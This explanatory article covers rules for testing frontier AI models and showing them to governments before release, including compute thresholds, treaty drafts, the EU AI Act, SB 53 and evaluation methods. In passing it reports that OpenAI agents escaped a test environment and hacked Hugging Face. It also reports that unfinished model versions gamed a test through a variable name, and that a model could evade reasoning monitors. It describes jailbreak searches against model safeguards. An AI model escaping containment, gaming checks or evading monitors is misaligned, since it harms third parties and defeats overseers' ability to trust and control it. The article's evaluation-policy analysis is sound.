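# Testing large AI systems and showing them to governments before release: treaties, treaty proposals and the EU AI Act

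## What it means to test an AI system and show it to a government before release

Testing an AI system before release means finding out what it can do, and what harm it could cause, before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. The developers of the most capable systems already do much of this testing voluntarily. Governments have proposed, and in some places adopted, rules that require developers to test their systems, and often to show the results or the system itself to a public authority before release. Some of these rules are in national or European law, and others are in international treaties, draft treaties or non-binding joint statements signed by governments.

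Suppose a company has finished training a new model and plans to start selling it next month. The government of a country where millions of people will use the model has not seen it, and does not know whether it could help an intruder break into a hospital's network or a novice make a biological weapon. The company may know. The rules respond to the question of whether the government should be able to find out before the release, and whether it should be able to stop the release if it objects to what it learns.

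*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that until recently governments learnt of new models only when a company announced them publicly or chose to give advance notice. Voluntary testing has since filled part of the gap, but governments cannot rely on it. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Britain's AI Security Institute had typically tested such models before release, but it would not get to test these, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The companies had only ever given the institute access voluntarily, so it had no right to insist.

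### The basic terms

A *frontier model*, or large-scale AI system, is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) whose abilities are near the limit of what current models can do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, define frontier systems as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced systems in existence, which is similar to Britain's wording for the first AI safety summit in 2023. Because this definition is relative, the models that qualify change with each new generation. Legislators who want a threshold that a company can check in advance usually set it by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold, and includes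 agents and robots built on the models. This definition covers more of what could do harm, but a developer would struggle to tell from it whether a duty applied.

A developer *releases* an AI system when it first makes the system available to anyone outside the company, whether through an app, through an interface for other programmers, or by publishing the model's weights. Weights are the numbers learnt in training, and once they are published, anyone can download them and run the model. The developer cannot withdraw copies that others have made, whereas it can shut down an app. EU law calls its own version of release "placing on the market". Neither term covers *internal use*, which is a developer's own use of a model it has not released.

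An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability and potential impact, made before or after it goes into use. Some evaluations give the model hacking exercises like those used to train security staff. Others, called uplift studies, compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The science of evaluation is still immature. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that rewording a test can change a model's score considerably, and they quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

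A *safety case* is a documented argument, backed by evidence such as these results, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack because it failed hacking tests that were easier than a real attack. The difficulty of the tests matters as much as the model's failure, but a table of scores leaves it out. Belfield notes that builders and operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce similar documents.

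An *AI safety institute* is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Scholefield and colleagues list others, under various names, in Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU. An institute need not be a regulator, so it may have the staff and skill to test a model but no legal power to make a developer provide one.

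### Four steps, from testing to approval

Rules on pre-release testing differ most in what they give the authority. They fall into four levels of increasing strength, and medicines law has an example of each.

A **testing duty** requires the developer to test, but not to show the results to anyone. US drug rules work this way for individual batches. The eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution* requires a manufacturer to confirm in the laboratory that each batch meets its specifications before releasing it, and *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the manufacturer's quality control unit to approve the production records. The authority can penalise a company that skipped the tests, but usually only after the product is out. A testing duty suits drug batches because their specifications are set before testing. Frontier models have no agreed specification, and the company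 that chooses the tests also profits from the release. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers recommend outside evaluators because of that conflict of interest.

Under a **notification duty**, the developer must tell an authority that a system exists or is about to be released. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), runs a Clinical Trial Notification scheme of this kind. The sponsor of a trial must notify the TGA before using an unapproved medicine, and the TGA does not evaluate the trial data at that point, as its *Clinical trials* explains. Notification gives the authority advance notice of what is coming and from whom, and in the Australian scheme the TGA can demand further information in writing. An ethics committee must also review the science and the risks of every trial. A notification duty for AI would have no such committee unless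 the law created one.

A **demonstration duty** is an obligation to give the authority test results, a safety case or access to the system before release. In Australia's other scheme, Clinical Trial Approval, the sponsor must submit summary scientific data for the regulator to evaluate before the trial starts. The authority can then form its own judgement, but the quality of that judgement depends on what it receives. The developer chooses which test results to submit, while a safety case lets officials challenge the developer's reasoning, and access lets them run tests that the developer did not think of or did not want. The authority still cannot veto the release. If it finds something alarming, it can warn, negotiate or use whatever other powers it has. The United States set up a voluntary arrangement of this sort in June 2026. Security agencies may get early access to the models most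 capable in cyber operations, but they have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

An **approval requirement** lets the authority block a release by withholding its consent. The TGA's *Review of the Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme* describes this rule in Australia, where the regulator must approve supply of the product before a trial under the scheme begins. Aviation has the same rule at a larger scale, where a new type of airliner may not carry passengers until the aviation authority has certified its design. The main difference between a demonstration duty and an approval requirement is who bears the risk when officials are unsure. An unanswered question about a model delays its release under an approval requirement but not under a demonstration duty. The delay protects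 the public from a hasty developer, but it also exposes the developer to a slow or timid authority. Approval also requires officials to be more confident about a model than evaluations can yet justify.

Governments can adopt these steps one at a time. Belfield proposes that developers first share their own test results, safety institutes later run independent tests, and regulators eventually decide whether to authorise release. An unsatisfied regulator could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training, so a refusal need not be final. Governments can also apply different steps to different products. In Australia, the sponsor of a clinical trial can usually choose its scheme, but the TGA intends the approval route for high-risk or novel treatments when little is known about their safety. Frontier models fit that description fairly well. The comparison is limited, though, because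 a clinical trial supplies a medicine to a known group of patients under a fixed protocol, while releasing a model makes it available to everyone at once.

### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds states but usually not the companies inside them. Governments negotiate a text and sign it, which normally signals only an intention to be bound, and each state then consents to be bound by ratifying it. If the treaty obliges its parties to ensure that developers test frontier models before release, each party must have or pass a national law that sets out which models count, which tests developers must run, which authority sees the results and what happens to a company that refuses. Companies must obey that law, but if parliament never passes it, the state is in breach of the treaty and a company still has no duty under the treaty to test its models.

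In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of national law without a further statute. But a clause that addresses governments in general terms still doesn't give a court a test to apply or name an authority to receive the results.

Civil aviation already works this way. States agree on safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. National authorities apply those standards to airlines and manufacturers, and the agency audits the states. One group of researchers has proposed an international AI organisation on this model, which would certify countries and leave them to regulate companies. Belfield prefers the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit facilities directly. Under that model too, inspectors could enter a company's data centre only if its government had agreed to let them in.

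Four kinds of instrument recur in this field, and they differ in how much of the route they cover.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What must happen before a company has a duty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with specific duties | The states that ratify it | National law that carries out the duty | Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons |
| Framework convention | The states that ratify it, mostly to general duties | Detailed national law, often after a further protocol | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change |
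| Political declaration | Nobody, in law | A government must decide to legislate | Joint statements at the AI summits |
| EU regulation | Companies and member states directly | The date of application must arrive | EU AI Act |

A framework convention is a binding treaty that leaves the detail to later protocols or national law, which lets states with different degrees of political will join early. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, is a framework convention. Because the detail may never follow, some of the scholars whom Scholefield and colleagues review want any such convention to list its protocols, with timetables, from the start. Other researchers think that rivalry between the United States, China and the EU rules out new treaties for now, and would rather build on declarations and technical standards.

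An EU regulation, by contrast, applies in every member state without national legislation, as the member states agreed in the EU's founding treaties. When the AI Act requires a developer to evaluate a model, that duty applies in all 27 countries on the same day, even if the developer has its headquarters in California.

### Why governments might act together, and why they hesitate

Any country could impose these duties on companies by itself, but one argument for an international agreement is that harm can cross borders. Someone in a country with no rules can use a model to attack a bank in a country with strict ones. Many governments are also poorly equipped to check models alone. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling the deployment of risky systems, among other things. It wants dangerous capabilities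 evaluated before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, and it wants countries to coordinate these evaluations so that they can understand each other's results.

Competition between states is another reason for an international agreement. A government that holds back its developers for three months of testing may fear that a rival will use that time to advance. If every government reasons like this, standards fall everywhere, which Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom. An agreement can remove this fear if each side can check that the others comply. Checking requires cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips runs through many countries.

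Belfield estimates that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, since hardly anyone else can afford to train frontier models. An agreement among the few states where those companies are based would cover most of the problem. His estimate assumes that progress will continue to depend on enormous amounts of computing power. Cheaper training methods would spread frontier models more widely and weaken the argument. The concentration of developers also gives other countries a reason to want a treaty, because their national laws have little effect on developers abroad. Safety institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own country, so other countries would have to rely on their results. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an agreement would need rules for recognising those results.

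This dependence is also the main reason for hesitation. If a country makes its own release rules stricter, foreign developers may launch there late or not at all. Treaties can make this problem worse. Under the proposal to certify countries, a certified state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A country that buys its models abroad would lose them by joining if the country that makes them stayed out.

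Events in 2026 showed that such countries can lose early access to a model because of another government's decision. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Earlier in the year, she adds, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In October the administration reportedly dropped its request about the British tests (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). These events don't prove that strict rules drive developers away, since Britain had imposed no duty for them to avoid. But a government that can lose access this way will be wary of giving developers a reason of their own to stay out.

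## Which AI systems are covered

Rules on pre-release testing usually cover a model if the computation used to train it exceeds a threshold. Above that threshold, the developer has duties or, under some draft treaties, may not build the model. The thresholds in force or under discussion range from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100,000, so one set of rules could ban a model that another does not cover.

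### Training computation as a first filter

Lawmakers cannot measure a model's danger directly, so they use a proxy that outsiders can measure. Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals for international agreements rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, which some researchers call an "initial filter". Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws, and more capable models can do more harm. Neither relationship is guaranteed to hold. Scaling laws only summarise what researchers have observed so far, and some improvements, such as better translation, do not make a model much more useful to an attacker. Training computation can still work as an initial filter because it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

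Computation also has practical advantages. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can trace who has them and restrict who gets them. A developer can work out the total before training starts, whereas it can measure a dangerous capability only once there is a model to test. The usual estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

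Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training text. The formula multiplies by six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition to process the token, then about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, the formula counts only those.

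Training a model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10¹¹) on 30 trillion tokens (3 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training one with 70 billion parameters (7 × 10¹⁰) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fourteenth as much.

The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model with further training, called post-training, and have to add that computation separately. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count post-training, and whether it should count the computation a model uses to answer questions.

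### Where the thresholds fall

The lowest thresholds are in draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, sets a "danger threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, above which states must regulate developers, and a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴, above which they must ban the system. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the risk of human extinction from AI, also bans training runs above 10²⁴ and requires states to report runs above 10²² before they begin. Scholefield and colleagues list several other proposals. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) would reserve models above 10²³ for a joint international laboratory and prohibit them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Robert Trager and others suggest 10²⁴ for their scheme for certifying countries, and the campaign group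 PauseAI proposes 10²⁵.

Legislators have chosen higher thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. President Biden's executive order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, uses the same figure, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). New York and Illinois have since adopted this threshold, and a bipartisan draft of a federal law also uses it.

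| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Large model (9 × 10²⁵) | Smaller model (6.3 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty | 10²¹ for regulation, 10²⁴ for a ban | Banned | Banned |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | 10²² for reporting, 10²⁴ for a ban | Banned | Banned |
| Bilge's TAISC draft | 10²³ for a joint laboratory, 2.5 × 10²⁵ for a ban | Banned | Joint laboratory only |
| Trager and others | 10²⁴ | Above | Above |
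| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Below |
| US order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Below | Below |

The large model is banned under three of the drafts but falls a tenth below the threshold in California's law. Its developer would have crossed that threshold by training on 34 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics worry such a cutoff will encourage companies to stay just below it. A company that planned its training run with the law in mind would give up little by doing so.

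The treaty drafters set their thresholds low because they want to stop dangerous development before it happens. But leading models now use far more training compute than they did in 2023. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts them at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times Miotti's moratorium threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Miotti's draft prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above the threshold, so a state that adopted it unchanged today would have to withdraw models already on sale.

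### Other ways to choose the systems

Some instruments regulate AI systems by **use and risk**, with no size limit. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A small program that ranks job applicants can therefore be subject to strict requirements even if its training used a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no size limit either. This approach covers harms such as discrimination, which depend more on where an organisation uses a system than on how powerful the system is. It suits frontier models poorly because they have no single use to assess on the day of release.

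California may extend some duties to every developer. Its law SB 53 was written for the largest developers, but an incident at one of them can still fall below its reporting threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the state concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In November state officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under such standards the developers of both example models would have duties.

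A **capability threshold** covers a model because of what it can do. The EU AI Act already uses one. Its test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined by comparison with the most advanced models. The 10²⁵ figure only creates a presumption that a model has them, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The developer of the large example model might well try, since the leading models used about eleven times as much computation by Sacks's figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of fixed thresholds, wants the US Congress to go further and have CAISI write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks in question.

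Capability is closer to what legislators care about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the duty to test it applies, and a developer that avoids testing can say it didn't know. PauseAI's proposal includes models that their developers expect to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but the group concedes that capabilities are hard to predict and that its threshold may be hard to enforce. A threshold based on comparison with the best models could also stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, even if the best models are far more capable by then.

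**Developer size** is easier to check. SB 53 applies its strictest rules only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Legislators raised the figure from $100 million in an earlier version to meet objections, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the aim is to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies. But revenue measures what a company can afford rather than how dangerous its model is. A well-funded start-up that has no customers and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP escapes the strictest rules, and so does a company that publishes its weights for free and earns little from them. The law also doesn't cover a rich company whose models stay below the computation threshold.

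Other measures of size could close some of these gaps. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative posted by the California Attorney General, lists four besides revenue and computation: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, annual AI research spending above $500 million, and more than 500 AI staff. The start-up without customers would probably meet at least one of these. The initiative also has a separate capability requirement.

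Finally, an authority can **designate** a model individually. The European Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act could cover the smaller example model this way. Designation is the most flexible method and the least predictable for a developer. Officials can use it only if they know the model exists and understand it well enough to justify the designation, and they often won't before release.

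The choice of method also affects which companies besides the developer have duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's law and SB 53 bind only developers, whereas SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Those suppliers can detect a large training run but cannot easily tell what the resulting model can do, so a duty on them depends on a computation threshold.

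### What training computation misses

Critics complain that computation thresholds cover too many models. When the Biden administration set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites the research group Epoch AI, which projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the projection is right, a rule meant for a handful of exceptional models will soon apply to ordinary ones, and their developers will have to pay for audits and reports that do little for safety.

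Critics also complain that the thresholds miss dangerous models. One reason is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between computation and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that thresholds written into law are therefore shortsighted.

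Developers can also stay below a threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's law originally covered distilled models explicitly, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. Defenders of thresholds can reply that the larger model was itself above the threshold, so an authority has already had a chance to examine it. That reply is weaker when a different company does the distilling or when the small model lacks the original's safeguards.

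Developers and users also spend computation after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and any model can attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. If the smaller example model writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁵ = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A thousand attempts take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two millionths of its training computation. A user could therefore improve the results considerably while staying far below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and adding this computation to the training total would barely change it.

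*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing thresholds imposes obligations based on the computation a model uses when it runs. It suggests that a capability which would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer and makes repeated attempts. If so, a model trained with a tenth of the computation in the EU's threshold could match one trained at California's. The reduction will vary by task, because repeated attempts help most when there is a quick way to tell which one succeeded. An attacker can run hacking code to see whether it works, but has no such quick check on a pathogen design.

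*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that models used about four times as much total computation in operation as in training, and predicts that operation's share will grow. It recommends counting both when measuring a model's performance. A rule on release would have difficulty counting computation in operation, because nobody knows before release how much people will use a model or how long they will let it think. A workable rule would probably have to base its threshold on training computation and require developers to test the model with a generous allowance of computation.

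### Revising the threshold and combining criteria

The usual reply to these criticisms is that authorities can revise the number. Miotti's draft treaty describes computation as an imperfect proxy and requires states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the number. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think revisions may be needed every couple of months. A treaty conference is unlikely to act that often, so a permanent body would need the power to make revisions. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It gives that power to a technical secretariat.

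The EU can change its thresholds more quickly than California can change its definitions. The European Commission can amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the AI Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. Early drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology makes annual recommendations and the Legislature must adopt any change (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, still listed which companies the policy should cover among the choices California had to make.

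Legislators who revise a threshold have to decide whether they are regulating a fixed level of danger or a small group of companies at the frontier. If the computation needed for some dangerous capability halved every year, a threshold meant to catch that capability would have to fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years. A threshold meant to catch only the leading developers would have to rise as they trained larger models. Miotti's draft says its thresholds will need to come down, while the Center for Data Innovation wants the category to stay small. Because the main reason for testing before release is what a model could do in the wrong hands, a fixed level of danger seems the better basis, although it will bring in more developers each year.

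Combining criteria eases the conflict. A low computation threshold can bring models to the authority's attention, and a second test can exempt those that pose little risk or whose developers are small. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a scheme of this kind, in which developers of the most capable models would test for catastrophic risks and answer to a government agency. The business blog Digital Applied (2026) says the scheme would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers also have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion on AI research and development. Sacks objected in November that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. The financial condition addresses most of that objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

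The number of parameters adds little as a criterion because it largely tracks training computation and is harder to monitor. Training data quality matters a great deal, but Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure it, and they find model architecture similarly hard to quantify. The EU's combination of criteria seems the most complete of those available, because a developer can argue for exempting a model that crosses the threshold, and the Commission can include one that stays below it.

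### When a modified model counts as new

Developers usually retrain a model on new data after release, and other companies fine-tune it for their own purposes, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers would never finish testing if they had to repeat it after every change, but without any retesting, a company could have a harmless version examined and release a more dangerous one a month later.

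Several rules also use computation thresholds for modified models. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the large example model, that threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning exceeded a computation threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* is far stricter and would ban any post-training run above 10²³ FLOP.

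SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the large example model would become a frontier model in California if its developer added slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP of such training. Developers must publish information about a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model when they deploy it, but the law gives no figure for what is substantial.

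*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. For the large example model, that is less than 9 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU's one-third threshold, so almost no fine-tuned version would count as a new model under the EU's rule. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and connecting a model to new tools can make it more dangerous without any training. A rule could cover these cases by requiring new tests whenever a change removed a safeguard or clearly increased a dangerous capability. The developer would have to run some quick checks after each significant update to know whether the rule applied, but these would cost much less than repeating the full set of tests.

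## What developers must test and what evidence they must show

Developers whose models fall under a rule have no agreed specification to test against, so their best guide to what to test for and what to hand over is what the leading testers already do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the method the institute was using in October 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 3 September, describes much the same steps from a developer's side.

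### The steps of an assessment

Testers first choose which risks to assess, since they can't test for everything. AISI picks those with the greatest potential for harm. In 2024 these included help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, manipulation of people's beliefs, and systems that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight. Testers then work out how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm. For example, OpenAI believes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices trying to make a known biological weapon, so several of its biology tests require the model to explain why an experiment went wrong.

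The next step is *elicitation*, bringing out everything the model can do. Asking a plain question often reveals less than a determined user could get from the model. AISI tries many prompts, gives the model tools such as internet access, trains it further on similar tasks and looks for ways around its refusals. Refusals can badly distort a score. On an OpenAI test of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many questions fully. When the company counted those answers as correct, the score was 90%, well above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. The model's real ability lies between the two figures. Testers can narrow the gap by using a *helpful-only* model, a version the developer has not trained to refuse.

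Dangerous-capability evaluations can take days or weeks. AISI begins with automated questions and tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying jump in ability, its staff spend one to two weeks on manual work, such as developing new attack strategies and closely reading individual successes and failures. Specialists spend several weeks on the most serious cases, sometimes with an uplift study. In 2024 AISI called this arrangement a work in progress, and it did not know how often the quick tests would miss something the slower ones would catch.

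A dangerous ability does less harm if the public cannot use it, so testers also attack the model's safeguards, usually with a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. For GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to running 80 processors for a year, searching automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. Such effort is necessary because attackers can keep trying. If a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Astra passes one of OpenAI's tests only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

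The tester then compares the results with a threshold, which it should have set before seeing them. Otherwise a company keen to launch can usually find a reason why a high score is harmless. AISI designs its experiments and drafts the report before it starts work on the model. OpenAI bases the thresholds for its main biology tests on how well human experts do.

| OpenAI's biology test | Warning threshold | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
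|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI therefore treats it as having "High" biological capability, meaning it could give a novice meaningful help. The company adds that laboratory studies with people might change this conclusion. Astra reached none of the thresholds on the four harder tests OpenAI used for its next level, "Critical". Those thresholds have a weaker basis, because OpenAI says most were difficult to set and it relied heavily on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

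Finally, the tester writes up the results. OpenAI's report gives its methods, thresholds and scores, and many of its doubts about them. The company has since corrected some figures. It published the report the day it released the model, so a government that relied on the public version would have learnt the results when everyone else did. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give the authorities a similar document, called a model report.

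### How the evidence reaches an authority

A developer can give an authority anything from a short summary to the model itself. Each form of evidence lets officials check something different.

| Form of evidence | What officials can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Which risks the developer tested for and what it concluded | The methods, the scores and the reasoning |
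| Full report | Whether the methods and thresholds support the conclusion | That the developer ran the tests as described and left nothing out |
| Safety case | Whether each step of the argument follows | That the evidence behind each step is accurate |
| Supervised access | Whether records, staff and repeated tests bear out the report | Whatever the developer keeps out of reach |
| Independent testing | How the model does on the officials' own tests | That the developer will release the same model |

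A summary can omit much of what is in the full report. It might state that Astra fell short of the Critical level in biology, but only the full report includes the fact that OpenAI has dropped two of its earlier tests for that level, and the reasons. In one of those tests, some unfinished versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test's software to determine how many correct answers to look for.

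A safety case has to connect such results to a conclusion. The developer identifies the hazards, describes how each could lead to harm and argues that its precautions keep the risk below a set level. In November 2024 AISI published a template for one of the simplest kinds of safety case, which argues that a model cannot do the harm. For cyberattacks, showing that the model failed the tests would not be enough. The developer would also have to show that it had considered all the serious ways to attack and that its staff had drawn out the model's full ability. An official who doubts either point can reject the conclusion without running any tests.

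OpenAI could not use this argument for Astra's cyber abilities because it found that Astra can discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model has to rest on its safeguards, which means estimating how long an attacker would need to defeat them and whether anyone would notice. AISI has also worked with outside researchers on an example of this kind of safety case. Alignment safety cases, which argue that a model will reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, are less mature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the work behind them from AISI, leading companies and research groups, and notes that none of it has been formally peer reviewed. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers hope mathematical proofs will eventually support safety cases. For now, developers have to use test results.

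With supervised access, officials or outside assessors work at the developer's premises or under its controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests starting with a low-cost arrangement in which assessors write tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. The assessors would rely on the company to run the tests honestly. Later they could inspect the training process itself, looking at samples of sensitive material on site so that nothing left the building. They could then examine things that tests of a finished model cannot show, such as whether the company's own safety checks would catch a badly behaved model.

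Independent testing relies least on the developer's word. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They published the results that November and December. Companies have since signed new agreements that let the American institute, CAISI, evaluate models before public release, according to NIST, its parent standards agency.

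Official testers can make mistakes too. Under the voluntary American scheme of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert can catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres carry out the assessments. These centres take no money from developers and already have secure facilities, so the main drawback would be some extra time.

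### What evaluators need from the developer

AISI wants two versions of each model, the one the developer plans to release and a helpful-only one. It also wants to be able to fine-tune the model and switch its safeguards on and off. With this access, it can measure a dangerous ability and then find out how much of it the safeguards keep from users. AISI also asks for regular discussions with the developer's own testers and for their results, to compare with its own. It wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, because a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model to answer them.

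Evaluators also need time. Outside testers have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for a monitor to check. But AISI did not have time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it could not tell whether the model would evade monitoring. To address the shortage of time, AISI has considered doing most of the testing on an earlier version that resembles the final model, though it is still unclear how close the resemblance must be.

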